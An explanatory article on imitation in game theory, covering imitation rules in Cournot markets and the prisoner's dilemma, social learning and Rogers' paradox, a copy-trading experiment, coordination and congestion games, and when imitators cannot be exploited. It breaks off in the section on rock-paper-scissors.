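# Imitation Among Interacting Agents: When Copying Success Helps and When It Harms

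## What does it mean to copy another player in a game?

In game theory, imitation means choosing what to do by copying what another player has done, usually a player who has done well. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Its textbook player finds the best choice by reasoning about everybody's options and interests, which an imitator does not do. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2012) describes imitation as an attractive rule of thumb for players who know little about the game but can see what others chose and how well those choices worked.

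An action sometimes earns a high payoff only because few others take it, and copying it then lowers that payoff. In some markets, when firms copy the most profitable one, every firm's profit falls to the competitive minimum. Whether this happens depends on the game, the exact copying rule and whom the imitator watches.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police arrest Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If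 both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, not the police) and confessing as defecting. Antony, Wu and Szeto (2011), in *Imitation with incomplete information in 2x2 games*, use a common set of payoffs, the same as in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

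| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs. Symmetry matters for imitation because a rival who earns more does so because of her action rather than, say, lower costs, so the imitator can at least hope to gain the same advantage by copying her.

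A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here the best response is always to defect, which yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player gains by changing alone. The only one here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do, are called social dilemmas.

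Players can only copy what has already been done, so the games that matter here are repeated ones. Players in these games can react to earlier rounds, which changes what it is sensible to do. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the two did not defect in every round. John Nash commented that the experiment did not settle what would be rational in a single round. In a repeated game, an action is what a player does in one round, while a strategy is a complete plan for what to do after any history of play.

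### A market with two firms

The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, too few to tell the rules of imitation apart. A market offers more actions. Friedman and colleagues designed the following one for a laboratory experiment in which people played 1,200 rounds.

Two firms sell the same good. In each round each firm chooses a quantity between 0.1 and 6. Buyers spend 120 in total whatever the price, so the price is 120 divided by the total quantity. A unit costs 10 to make, and each firm also receives 10 per round from other business. A firm's profit is therefore

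profit = 10 + own quantity × (120 / total quantity − 10).

Economists call a market of this type, in which firms choose quantities and one price clears the market, a Cournot game, after the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot. Three outcomes serve as benchmarks:

| Outcome | Quantity per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Joint profit | Units buyers get for 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
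| Cartel | 0.1 | 600 | 69 | 138 | 0.2 |
| Nash | 3 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 6 |
| Competitive | 6 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

The two firms' combined profit is 140 minus 10 times their total quantity. Each extra unit lowers it by 10, whichever firm makes it, so the cartel outcome is for both firms to produce as little as the game allows.

Neither firm would stay there if it looked only at its own profit in that round. If its rival produces r, a firm earns most by producing √(12r) − r, the quantity at which the slope of its profit formula is zero. This is its best response. When the rival produces 0.1, the best response is about 1, which raises the firm's profit from 69 to about 109 and cuts the rival's to about 20. The best response equals the rival's quantity only when both produce 3, which is the Nash outcome. At the competitive outcome (also called Walrasian in this literature), the price has fallen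 to the unit cost, and the firms earn only their 10 from other business.

### Five rules of imitation

Suppose that firm A produced 2 units in the last round and firm B produced 4. At a price of 20, A earned 30 and B earned 50. Each firm's next move depends on the rule it follows.

A player using *tit-for-tat* copies the opponent's previous move, regardless of what that move earned. The rule is famous from Axelrod's tournaments, where it also opened by cooperating. Because many games have no obviously cooperative action, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) allow any opening move in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*

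*Matching* means moving towards the average action of the other players, again without regard to payoffs. With two players, moving all the way to the other's action is tit-for-tat. Friedman and colleagues suggest that players might match because they like to conform, because they believe popular choices are good ones, or as a deliberate policy to show rivals that they will respond to any expansion by expanding too.

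A player who follows *imitate-if-better* copies the opponent's last action if it earned strictly more than her own, and otherwise repeats her own. A player who follows *imitate-the-best* copies the action that earned the most in the last round among all the players she observed, including herself. With two players, the rules differ only when payoffs tie, in which case Duersch and colleagues let a player of imitate-the-best either switch or stay. In the two-firm market, both rules always lead to the same action, because the firms earn equal profits only when they produce equal quantities. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends imitate-if-better to larger groups by having a player copy the highest earner among the others if that player earned more than she did.

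*Proportional imitation* is more cautious. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996), each individual observes one other, never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. To keep this probability from exceeding 1, the constant of proportionality can be at most 1 divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Profits in the two-firm market run from 10 to about 109, so the constant is at most about 1/99. At that maximum, a profit gap of 20 gives firm A about a one in five chance of switching.

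The table sets the rules side by side, with best response added for contrast.

| Rule | What the player needs to know | Firm A (made 2, earned 30) | Firm B (made 4, earned 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The opponent's action | 4 | 2 |
| Matching, halfway | The others' actions | 3 | 3 |
| Imitate-if-better | The opponent's action and both payoffs | 4 | 4 |
| Imitate-the-best | Every observed player's action and payoff | 4 | 4 |
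| Proportional imitation | One other player's action and payoff, one's own payoff, the range of possible payoffs | 4 with a chance of about 0.2, otherwise 2 | 4 |
| Best response | The rival's action, the demand curve and the costs | about 2.9 | about 2.9 |

Most of the differences between the rules appear in firm B's column, because firm A, the less successful firm, ends up at 4 under three of the rules. Firm B is ahead, so it keeps its quantity under any rule based on payoffs, but it drops to 2 under tit-for-tat. If both firms play tit-for-tat, they keep swapping quantities forever, a pattern that Friedman and colleagues call "blinkers".

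The difference between matching and imitate-the-best is even clearer with three firms. Suppose three firms in the same kind of market produce 1, 2 and 3. The price is again 20, and they earn 20, 30 and 40. The middle firm stays at 2 if it matches, because 2 is already the average of 1 and 3, but it moves to 3 if it imitates the best.

Paying attention to payoffs can also make a player less forgiving. Suppose two players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma until one of them defects once and then returns to cooperation. A tit-for-tat player defects once in reply and then cooperates again. An imitate-if-better player switches to defection because she earned 0 against the other's 5. In the next round she earns 5 against 0, so she has no reason to copy the other player and keeps defecting permanently. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, notes that in this game the rule amounts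 to "Grim Trigger", the strategy of cooperating until the other player first defects and then always defecting.

None of the five imitation rules requires a player to know the demand curve, the costs or even that the game is a Cournot game. A player who wants to play a best response needs either all of this knowledge or a long run of trial and error.

### Copying an action and copying a strategy

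All five rules concern actions, either a quantity or a choice between cooperating and defecting. Many models of how behaviour spreads make the stronger assumption that a player can copy another's whole strategy. Copying an action and copying a strategy are the same in a one-shot game, but they differ in a repeated game because an observer sees only the parts of a strategy that come up in play. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) makes the general point that a player may be unable to infer conditional behaviour accurately by playing against it.

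In an example from Antony and colleagues, a strategy has five entries: an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible results of the previous round. Alice always defects, and Bob plays tit-for-tat. In the first round she defects and he cooperates, and from then on both defect. Alice then decides to imitate Bob. She copies the three entries she has seen: his opening move, his reply to being betrayed, and his reply to mutual defection. She has never seen his replies to mutual cooperation or to a round in which he defected against a cooperator. Bob cooperates in both cases, but Alice keeps her own habit of defecting. Her new strategy is to cooperate in the first round and defect in every round after that.

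A strategy can do well and still fail to spread because others cannot learn it from watching. In Antony and colleagues' population models, an always-defecting player could not become a tit-for-tat player by partially copying a cooperative one, and tit-for-tat ended up rarer than when imitators could copy everything.

Firms may also copy at a higher level, by adopting another firm's way of making decisions. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) models firms that sometimes reconsider whether to set quantities by imitation or by best response, judging each method by its average past profits. A firm that copies another's method may still produce a very different quantity.

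### Rivals and counterparts

The player being copied may also be either a rival, who plays in the same game as the imitator, or a counterpart, who has the same role in a separate, identical game. Ueda gives the example of two firms that both make apple juice and orange juice, whose markets work almost alike. Alice sets the first firm's output of apple juice, and Bob sets its output of orange juice. Alice knows little about her market and wants to save effort, so she copies Bob, her counterpart. Her rival is the person who sets the second firm's output of apple juice.

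Suppose again that firm A produces 2, firm B produces 4, and A earns 30. In an identical market elsewhere, A's counterpart produces 3 and its rival produces 2. The total there is 5, the price is 24, and the counterpart earns 52. If A copies its higher-earning rival, it moves to 4. If it copies its higher-earning counterpart, it moves to 3. If B stays at 4, A's profit remains 30 after the first move and rises to about 31 after the second.

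Two firms that produce the same quantity earn the same profit if they are in the same market, but not necessarily if they are in different markets. A counterpart that produces 2, just like A, earns 70 if its rival produces only 1. A player who copies counterparts may therefore see the same action earn both 30 and 70, and has to decide how to rate it. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, consider rating it by the highest payoff observed or by the average. They conclude that in Cournot games, whom a player imitates matters more than how.

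### Who gains?

In the earlier example of two firms producing 2 and 4 units, suppose both imitate the best. Firm A moves to 4 and B stays, so both now earn 30. Whether imitation worked depends on the measure. Firm A gained in relative payoff, which is one player's payoff minus the other's in the same round, because it was 20 behind and is now level. The firms lost in joint payoff, the sum over the players, because their combined profit fell from 80 to 60. Outsiders, people whom the game affects but who do not play it, did well, since buyers now get 8 units instead of 6 for their 120.

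Matching a rival's profit is also different from earning a high profit. If the rival produces 6, a firm that copies it earns 10, and so does the rival. A firm that instead plays its best response, about 2.5, earns about 20 while the rival earns about 35. The best response doubles the firm's profit but leaves it well behind the rival. Which firm has done better depends on whether one cares about the gap or the profit, and many of the theorems that favor imitation concern the gap.

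When the firms go from the Nash to the competitive outcome, they lose a combined 60, while buyers gain about 83. Buyers get twice as many units for the same money, and 83 is what the extra units are worth if each is valued at the highest price buyers would have paid for it. Economists who study these games often leave out the buyers' gains. Friedman and colleagues state that consumers do not count as players, so "social efficiency" in their paper means the highest joint profit, which is the cartel outcome. A competition authority would use "efficiency" for nearly the opposite outcome.

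The outcome of a prisoner's dilemma can also matter to outsiders. Tanya and Cinque do best as a pair if both stay silent, but that is presumably the worst outcome for the bank.

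## When does copying a successful player pay?

Copying is easiest to judge when one person's choice does not affect how well the same choice works for anyone else. A farmer who plants the same wheat as a successful neighbour does not reduce the neighbour's harvest, and can expect a similar harvest on similar soil. The main risks are that the neighbour was lucky, or that what worked last year no longer works.

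### Luck and the top earner

Schlag derived proportional imitation from a model of this kind. In each round, everyone in a population picks one of several actions, and each action gives a random payoff with odds that never change. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. Before choosing again, each person sees one other person's latest action and payoff. She remembers nothing from before the latest round and knows in advance only the lowest and highest possible payoffs.

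Schlag calls a rule "improving" if a randomly chosen member of the population who follows it can expect to earn at least as much in the next round as in this one, whatever the payoffs of the actions and however many people use each of them. Equivalently, if everyone follows the rule, the population's average expected payoff never falls. An improving rule only lets a person switch to an action she has just seen. An action she has not seen might be the worst one available, so a rule that tries it fails in some environments.

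Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 100. A safe action always pays 60. A risky action pays 100 with probability 55% and 0 otherwise, so it averages 55, slightly less than the safe action. The table shows how often a person switches after seeing someone who used the other action.

| Rule | Safe user switches to risky | Risky user switches to safe | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-if-better | 55% | 45% | towards risky |
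| Proportional imitation | 22% | 27% | towards safe |

Imitate-if-better goes wrong because it depends only on how often the risky action wins, not on the size of the wins and losses. The risky action beats the safe one by 40 when it wins and falls short by 60 when it loses. Under proportional imitation, the probability of copying a better-paid player is the payoff difference divided by the range of payoffs, 100. A safe user who compares payoffs with a risky user therefore switches with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 22%, and a risky user who compares payoffs with a safe user switches with probability 0.45 × 0.6 = 27%. The 5-point gap equals the difference in average payoff, 5, divided by the same range.

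That match does not depend on the particular numbers. If the chance of switching is proportional to the difference in payoff, then the average chance of switching is proportional to the difference in average payoff, however the luck is distributed. By Schlag's theorem, a rule is improving if and only if people switch only by copying and, when two people with different actions observe each other, the difference between their chances of switching is proportional to the difference between their payoffs. A rule that uses the largest possible constant of proportionality, as in the example, gains at least as much as any other improving rule in every environment.

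Another rule with this property is to ignore the other person's payoff and copy with a probability equal to one's own shortfall from the maximum payoff, divided by the payoff range. In the example, safe users would switch 40% of the time and risky users 45% of the time, so the gap is again 5 points. Schlag prefers proportional imitation because people who follow it never copy someone who did worse, and they switch least often.

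Imitate-if-better can also drive people away from a good action. In Schlag's example, the risky action is better on average but yields less than the safe one more than half the time, and a large population following this rule ends up entirely on the safe action.

Copying the top earner out of a larger group makes luck matter more. Suppose the risky action now pays 100 only one time in five, so it averages 20, while the safe action pays 60. A large population starts evenly split between the two. Each round, everyone compares herself with ten random others and copies whoever earned the most, so anyone who sees even one winner picks the risky action. Its share rises to about 69% after one round and eventually to about 95%, and the average payoff falls from 40 to 22. If everyone saw only two others, the risky action would die out, because few people would see a winner.

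Schlag (1996), in *Which one should I imitate?*, extends the model to people who each observe two others and shows that imitate-the-best still fails the requirement. In a case that fits his conditions, the safe action yields 20, while the risky one yields 100 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. The risky action averages 25, but people abandon it because too few of them see it succeed. With two observations, no rule is best in every environment. Schlag recommends a variant of proportional imitation in which people are more likely to copy one person when the other did badly.

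Proportional imitation is slow when the actions have similar average payoffs. In the 60-against-55 example, a population split evenly between the two actions raises its average payoff by only about 0.06 per round. The requirement is also strict, since a rule that does very well in likely environments fails it by doing slightly badly in unlikely ones. Someone who knows more about the environment can use a less cautious rule. If luck affects every action in the same way, imitate-if-better is also improving, and it would be the best rule if people could see one another's expected payoffs instead of single results.

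### Following the winners on a trading platform

Investors face the same difficulty, since a trader may top a ranking because a risky bet succeeded. On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, users see rankings of other investors and can set their accounts to copy someone's trades automatically. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) found that on four such platforms, the top 5% of copied traders accounted for between 61% and 93% of all copying.

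They then ran an experiment with 176 people at the University of Heidelberg. Each participant first picked one of four lotteries, as a measure of her taste for risk, and then twice chose among four assets with a starting price of 100. Asset A stayed at 100. The prices of the other three moved at random over 40 periods, and the owner could sell at any time.

Asset D was the riskiest. According to the *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019), it had a 4% chance in each period of crashing to 50 for good, and otherwise it rose by 10% or fell by 3% with equal probability. Only about one in five such assets gets through all 40 periods without a crash. Those that do are worth nearly 400 on average, but the average including those that crash is about 118. If held to the end, the moderately risky asset C averages about 127 and the low-risk asset B about 122.

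Eighty participants made both choices without any information about other people. Two more groups of 48 made the first choice in the same way, but before the second choice they saw a list of what the original eighty had chosen and earned in their first round, with the highest earner at the top. One of these groups could only choose an asset. The other could either choose an asset or press a button to copy someone on the list and earn whatever that person had earned in the second round.

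In the group without information, 32.5% chose asset D in the second round. Among those who saw the ranking but had no copy button, 48% did. In the group with the button, 17 of 48 people copied someone. Twelve of them copied the top earner, and 15 copied a trader who had chosen D. In total, 65% of this group either chose D or copied someone who had, although judging by their lottery choices, only one of the 48 should have wanted D. People who had chosen the more cautious lotteries were more likely to copy. In this group, 29% looked only at the top five names in the ranking, so they never saw how badly D could turn out.

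The ranking by itself seems to have caused much of the shift. The button's added effect is harder to determine. Of the 31 people who could have copied but did not, 52% chose D. But cautious people had tended to copy, so these 31 were probably bolder than average to begin with.

It is also unclear whether copying hurt anyone. The group with the button earned the most on average, because the top-ranked trader, whom twelve people had followed, switched to the low-risk asset B in the second round and did well with it. Apesteguia and colleagues attribute this to luck and judge each choice by the person's own taste for risk. Their measure of that taste is rough, since even in the first round, before anyone had seen a ranking, only 45% of participants chose the asset that their lottery choice predicted. In 2018 they concluded that copy trading reduces welfare and leads to excessive risk taking.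 The published abstract of *Copy Trading* keeps only the conclusion about risk.

### What happens when everybody copies

Even when luck plays no part, copying can fail if the world changes. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers compared people who find out for themselves what works with people who copy others. Finding out takes more effort than copying but gives current information, whereas the person copied may be doing what used to work.

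Suppose that the right behaviour gives a payoff of 10 and any other gives 0, and that the right behaviour has a one in five chance of changing each round. An individual learner always finds it, but searching reduces her payoff by 4, to 6. A copier avoids this loss by doing what a random member of the population did in the previous round. The long-run payoffs are as follows.

| Share of copiers | Copier's average payoff | Individual learner's payoff |
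|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 6 |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 6 |

When copiers are rare, a copier almost always copies someone who learned independently, so she is wrong only if the world has changed since that person learned. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy one another and pass on outdated behaviour. If the more successful way of learning spreads, the share of copiers rises until it reaches 62.5%. Copying spreads because it benefited the people who did it, but at that point everyone earns 6, exactly what they would earn if nobody copied.

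Researchers call this Rogers' paradox, and it also appears in more elaborate models. In *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, the options' payoffs change over time, and the copiers' payoff falls steadily towards zero as their share of the population grows. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age groups to Rogers' model, and copying still does not raise the population's average payoff.

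The paradox depends on people being either pure learners or pure copiers. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed "critical social learning", in which a person copies first and searches for herself only if the copied behaviour disappoints. In the example, such a person earns 10 when the copy works and 6 when it does not, so she never does worse than a learner. If everyone does this, everyone ends each round with the right behaviour, copies made in the next round are right 80% of the time, and the average payoff is 9.2. The population gains because its members search in only one round in five. This assumes that people can tell that a behaviour has failed without losing much, and that they still have time to look for a better one. Copying a stock-market investment does not meet the first condition, because the buyer learns of the failure by losing the money.

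Economists have found a related problem among people who reason carefully about when to search. If people can see the results of each other's experiments, each has a reason to wait for others to experiment, and the group tries too few new things. According to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, several laboratory studies found less exploration in groups, but the evidence is mixed.

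### A tournament of learning strategies

Rogers's model allows only two kinds of people. Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, wanted to see how a wider range of strategies would do, and held a computer tournament with a first prize of €10,000. Their simulated world contained 100 behaviours, most of which paid little while a few paid a lot, and each payoff had some chance of changing in every round. In each round an agent made one of three moves:

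- *Innovate* revealed the true payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know.
- *Observe* showed the agent a behaviour that another agent was performing and roughly what it paid, with some chance of error.
- *Exploit* performed a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

An agent therefore earned nothing in any round it spent learning, whether it used Innovate or Observe. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average. Those with a higher average payoff over their lives were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation.

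Entrants submitted 104 strategies, which competed in pairs. The best ten then competed all together under many different conditions. The more a strategy relied on Observe when it learned, the better it tended to do. The winner, *discountmachine* by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers rewrote it to learn only by innovating, it came last of the ten. In a direct contest between the two versions, the innovating one gained a foothold only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing in every round.

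This surprised the organisers, because observing often failed to teach an agent anything new. In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves were wasted in this way, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying still did well because agents who knew several behaviours performed the best one they knew. If the payoffs of all the behaviours average 10, innovating gives a behaviour with an average payoff of 10. With the distribution used in the tournament, the better of two random behaviours has an average payoff of 15, and the best of three about 18. An agent that copies another who knows two or three behaviours therefore gets a better one, on average, than it would by innovating. When the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers could no longer benefit in this way, copying did poorly.

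Observe did not target the highest earners, so this was not imitate-the-best. Copying did well even when errors in the observed payoffs were very large. A person can therefore gain from copying people whose payoffs she cannot see, if those people have tried several things and kept the best.

The winning strategy also allowed for information going out of date. It estimated a known behaviour's current payoff as a weighted average of the payoff it remembered and the average payoff of all behaviours, giving the remembered payoff less weight the older the memory was and the faster payoffs changed. Suppose an agent saw a behaviour yield 20 ten rounds ago, the average is 5, and payoffs change with a 10% chance per round. The chance that the payoff has not changed is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so the estimate is 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 5, or about 10. The top two strategies both used this formula,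 which is a fairly precise form of selective copying.

The organisers also ran each of the ten finalists in a population of its own. The better a strategy had placed in the tournament, the lower its population's average payoff tended to be. Agents that only copy need other agents to discover new behaviours. In a population of their own, they found new behaviours only through copying errors, and when the organisers removed these errors, the population could not keep its payoffs high. Rogers's worry therefore applies to the population, although copiers in the tournament did not lose their individual advantage as easily as his model suggests.

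### Coordination games

In all these settings, a behaviour's payoff doesn't depend on how many people adopt it. In a coordination game, the payoff is higher if others adopt it too. Suppose two people can each either join a shared project or work alone. Anyone who works alone gets 3, whatever the other person does. If both join the project, each gets 5, but if only one joins, that person gets nothing.

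| | Other joins | Other works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Work alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which both players do the same thing. Both joining is efficient, because it gives both players higher payoffs. Both working alone is safer, or "risk-dominant" in game theory. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to do either, joining yields 2.5 on average and working alone yields 3.

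Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied which convention a population settles on if people occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Suppose 60 people move to whichever action has the higher average payoff against everyone else, which in a large population is the same as a best response. Joining is better only if more than 60% of the others join. If everyone works alone, at least 36 people have to join by mistake at the same time before joining is better for the rest. If everyone joins, 24 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make working alone better. When mistakes are rare, 36 at once are far less likely than 24. As mistakes become ever rarer, the population therefore spends almost all its time working alone, which makes this safe convention the only "stochastically stable" state.

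*Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) changes the matching and learning rules. Each person meets one random partner per round, and people then switch to whichever action earned more on average in that round. If everyone works alone and two people join by mistake, those two might meet. They would then earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3, so the whole population would copy them. This takes only two mistakes and a chance meeting, whatever the population size. In the other direction, at least 18 of the 60 people must work alone by mistake before joining earns less than 3 on average. The efficient convention, joining, is therefore the stochastically stable one.

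The pair did well because they were lucky enough to meet, and everyone then copied them. Copying lucky winners was a mistake in the earlier example with a risky action, because the next person to take that action could not expect to earn 100 as the winners had. Here, everyone earns 5 once they have all copied the lucky pair. Copying a lucky success works well if the success becomes more likely as more people copy it.

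This result depends on random meetings. If each of the 60 played all the others in every round, the two who joined would meet each other in only one of their 59 games and average less than 0.1, so nobody would copy them. The result also describes what happens as mistakes become vanishingly rare, and at a realistic rate of mistakes, population size can matter too.

### Congestion games

In a congestion game, an action's payoff falls as more people choose it. Drivers choosing between roads are the standard example, with travel time in place of payoffs. Their interests conflict when they want the same road, but whenever any of them switches to a faster road, the same total falls. This total is the sum, over all roads, of the travel time with one driver on the road, with two drivers, and so on up to the current number. If one driver changes roads and saves ten minutes, the total falls by exactly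 ten minutes. The economist Robert Rosenthal used this total, called a potential, to show that drivers who switch one at a time to faster roads must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium.

When many drivers switch to a faster route at once, they can make it slower than the one they left. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a main road that always takes 100 minutes and a shortcut that takes 100 minutes with 500 users. The shortcut's travel time is proportional to the tenth power of its number of users, so with its current 400 users it takes about 11 minutes. Each of the 600 drivers on the main road asks one random driver which route she took, and about 240 of them hear about the shortcut. If all 240 switch, the shortcut has 640 users and takes almost 20 hours.

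Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, studied a rule that avoids this. A driver who hears about a faster road works out how long it would take her if she alone switched. If the saving is large enough, she switches with a probability proportional to the saving as a share of her current travel time, divided by a number that measures how steeply travel times can rise. In the example, dividing by that number, which is 10, cuts the number of drivers who switch from about 214 to about 21, so the shortcut takes 18 minutes instead of about 13 hours. More drivers can then switch in later rounds. Schlag's rule also makes the chance of copying proportional to the gain, but it does so because a single payoff may be luck, while this rule does so because many drivers are copying at the same time.

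Ackermann and colleagues prove that under this rule the potential falls on average in every round, until nobody can save more than a small amount by copying someone else. The population gets close to this point quickly. A state is approximately stable if all but a small fraction of drivers have travel times near the average. With the longest possible travel time fixed, the bound on the expected number of rounds needed to reach such a state grows with the logarithm of the number of drivers and does not depend on the number of roads. Going from a thousand drivers to a million therefore roughly doubles the bound. Getting every driver close to the average takes much longer, and if only one driver may copy at a time, reaching a stable state takes exponentially many steps in some networks.

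The rule is more demanding than the imitation rules of the two-firm market, because drivers must predict how their own arrival would affect a road. Drivers also cannot find an unused road by copying, so if all the users of a good road happen to leave it in the same round, copying will not bring anyone back to it. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is very unlikely in the simplest networks, where each route is a single road that takes no time when empty. If travel times there also rise in proportion to traffic, the average total travel time ends up within a constant factor of the best possible. For other networks, they suggest that drivers occasionally try a road at random instead of copying. With a suitable mix of the two, drivers reach a Nash equilibrium in the long run.

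## Can an opponent get ahead of a player who copies her?

In the settings so far, nobody was trying to exploit an imitator. In a two-player game, one player may realise that the other is copying her and plan her moves accordingly. The imitator seems easy to exploit, because if she knows his rule, she can predict everything he will do.

An experiment suggested otherwise. People played a two-firm Cournot game against computers that followed various learning rules, and on average they easily beat every rule except imitate-the-best. This led Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, to ask in which games no opponent can get far ahead of an imitator. They consider the toughest opponent possible. She knows the imitator's rule and his first action, never makes a mistake, has unlimited patience and cares only about beating him. If she cannot get far ahead, nobody can. (As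 in their later work, the imitator is "he" here and the opponent "she".)

The opponent's lead in a round is her relative payoff, and her total lead is the sum over all rounds so far. The imitator's rule is *essentially unbeatable* if her total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round, whatever she does, whatever his first action is and however long the game lasts. The definition allows her one good round because he may start with a poor action, before he has anything to copy. A weaker guarantee is that her total lead has some upper limit. If her total lead can grow without limit, Duersch and colleagues call the imitator a "money pump".

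### The game of chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the imitator plays tit-for-tat and starts by swerving. If the opponent goes straight, she earns 4 to his 1 and leads by 3. She can gain another 3 only if he swerves again, which he won't do until the round after she swerves. But when she swerves, he is still going straight, so she earns 1 to his 4 and loses her lead. Her lead therefore never exceeds 3.

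If he plays imitate-if-better, she can get the payoff of 3 only once. He then copies her by going straight, and since she never earns more than he does in any later round, he keeps going straight.

An opponent who cares only about her own payoff does best to swerve in every round of a long game, which gives both players 3 per round. Against tit-for-tat, alternating between the two actions would give her only 2.5 on average. Against imitate-if-better, going straight once would earn her 4 in that round but at most 1 in every later round.

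### Why the leads cancel

In some games, every action has a score f such that a player who chooses x against y always earns f(x) − f(y) more than her opponent. In chicken, going straight has a score of 3 and swerving 0. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting has a score of 5 and cooperating 0. Every symmetric game with two players and two actions has such scores, because the players' payoffs can differ only when they choose different actions, and there is only one such pair of actions.

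Suppose the opponent plays x₁, x₂ and x₃ against a tit-for-tat player whose first action is y₁. He then plays y₁, x₁ and x₂, so her total lead is

[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₃) − f(x₂)] = f(x₃) − f(y₁).

However many rounds they play, her total lead equals the lead she would have in a single round if she played her last action against his first, because the scores in between cancel. It therefore can't exceed the largest lead possible in one round.

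For imitate-if-better and imitate-the-best, the proof needs one more step. After any round, the imitator's next action has at least as high a score as the one the opponent has just played. He either copies her action, which makes the scores equal, or keeps his own because he was not behind, which means its score was already at least as high as hers. Her total lead is therefore at most f(x₃) − f(y₁).

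A symmetric two-player game has such scores if and only if it is an *exact potential game*. An exact potential game has a potential, a single function of everybody's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. Rosenthal's total for the drivers works this way, with time saved in place of payoff gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. Switching to defection gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the potential rises by the same amounts.

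Duersch and colleagues proved in 2014 that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is an exact potential game. The cancelling scores prove the "if" part. For the "only if" part, take any three actions a, b and c. An opponent who repeats them in that order against tit-for-tat gains some amount per cycle, and repeating them in reverse order gives her the same amount with the opposite sign. Since tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable, she cannot gain without limit in either order, so the amount must be zero. The lead of c over a therefore equals the lead of c over b plus the lead of b over a, so the leads add up as differences between scores do.

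In exact potential games, the guarantee covers every rule under which a player copies his opponent whenever he was behind, and otherwise either copies her or repeats his own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, these rules include always defecting but not tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Against it, an opponent who defects every other round gains 5 each time and never triggers a defection in return.

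Many standard economic models are exact potential games. A game is one if each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on her own action, a part that depends on the other player's action and a part that is the same for both. The shared part cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. In the table, x is the player's own choice, y is the other player's choice, c(x) is a cost and the other letters are constants.

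| Game | Payoff | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot game in which price falls in a straight line | x(b − x − y) − c(x) | x(b − x) − c(x) |
| Price competition between similar but not identical products | (x − k)(a + by − x/2) | (a + bk + k/2)x − x²/2 |
| Public good | g(x, y) − c(x), with g the same for both | −c(x) |
| Joint work that is only as good as the smaller effort | min(x, y) − c(x) | −c(x) |
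| Shared resource, such as a fishery | w(e − x) + ax − bx(x + y) | (a − w)x − bx² |

For a public good or joint work, the score is just the cost with a minus sign, so whoever contributes less is ahead.

### When an opponent can win again and again

Rock-paper-scissors has no such scores, because each action loses to another. If an imitator starts with rock, his opponent can win every round by playing paper, then scissors when he copies her paper, then rock when he copies her scissors, and so on.

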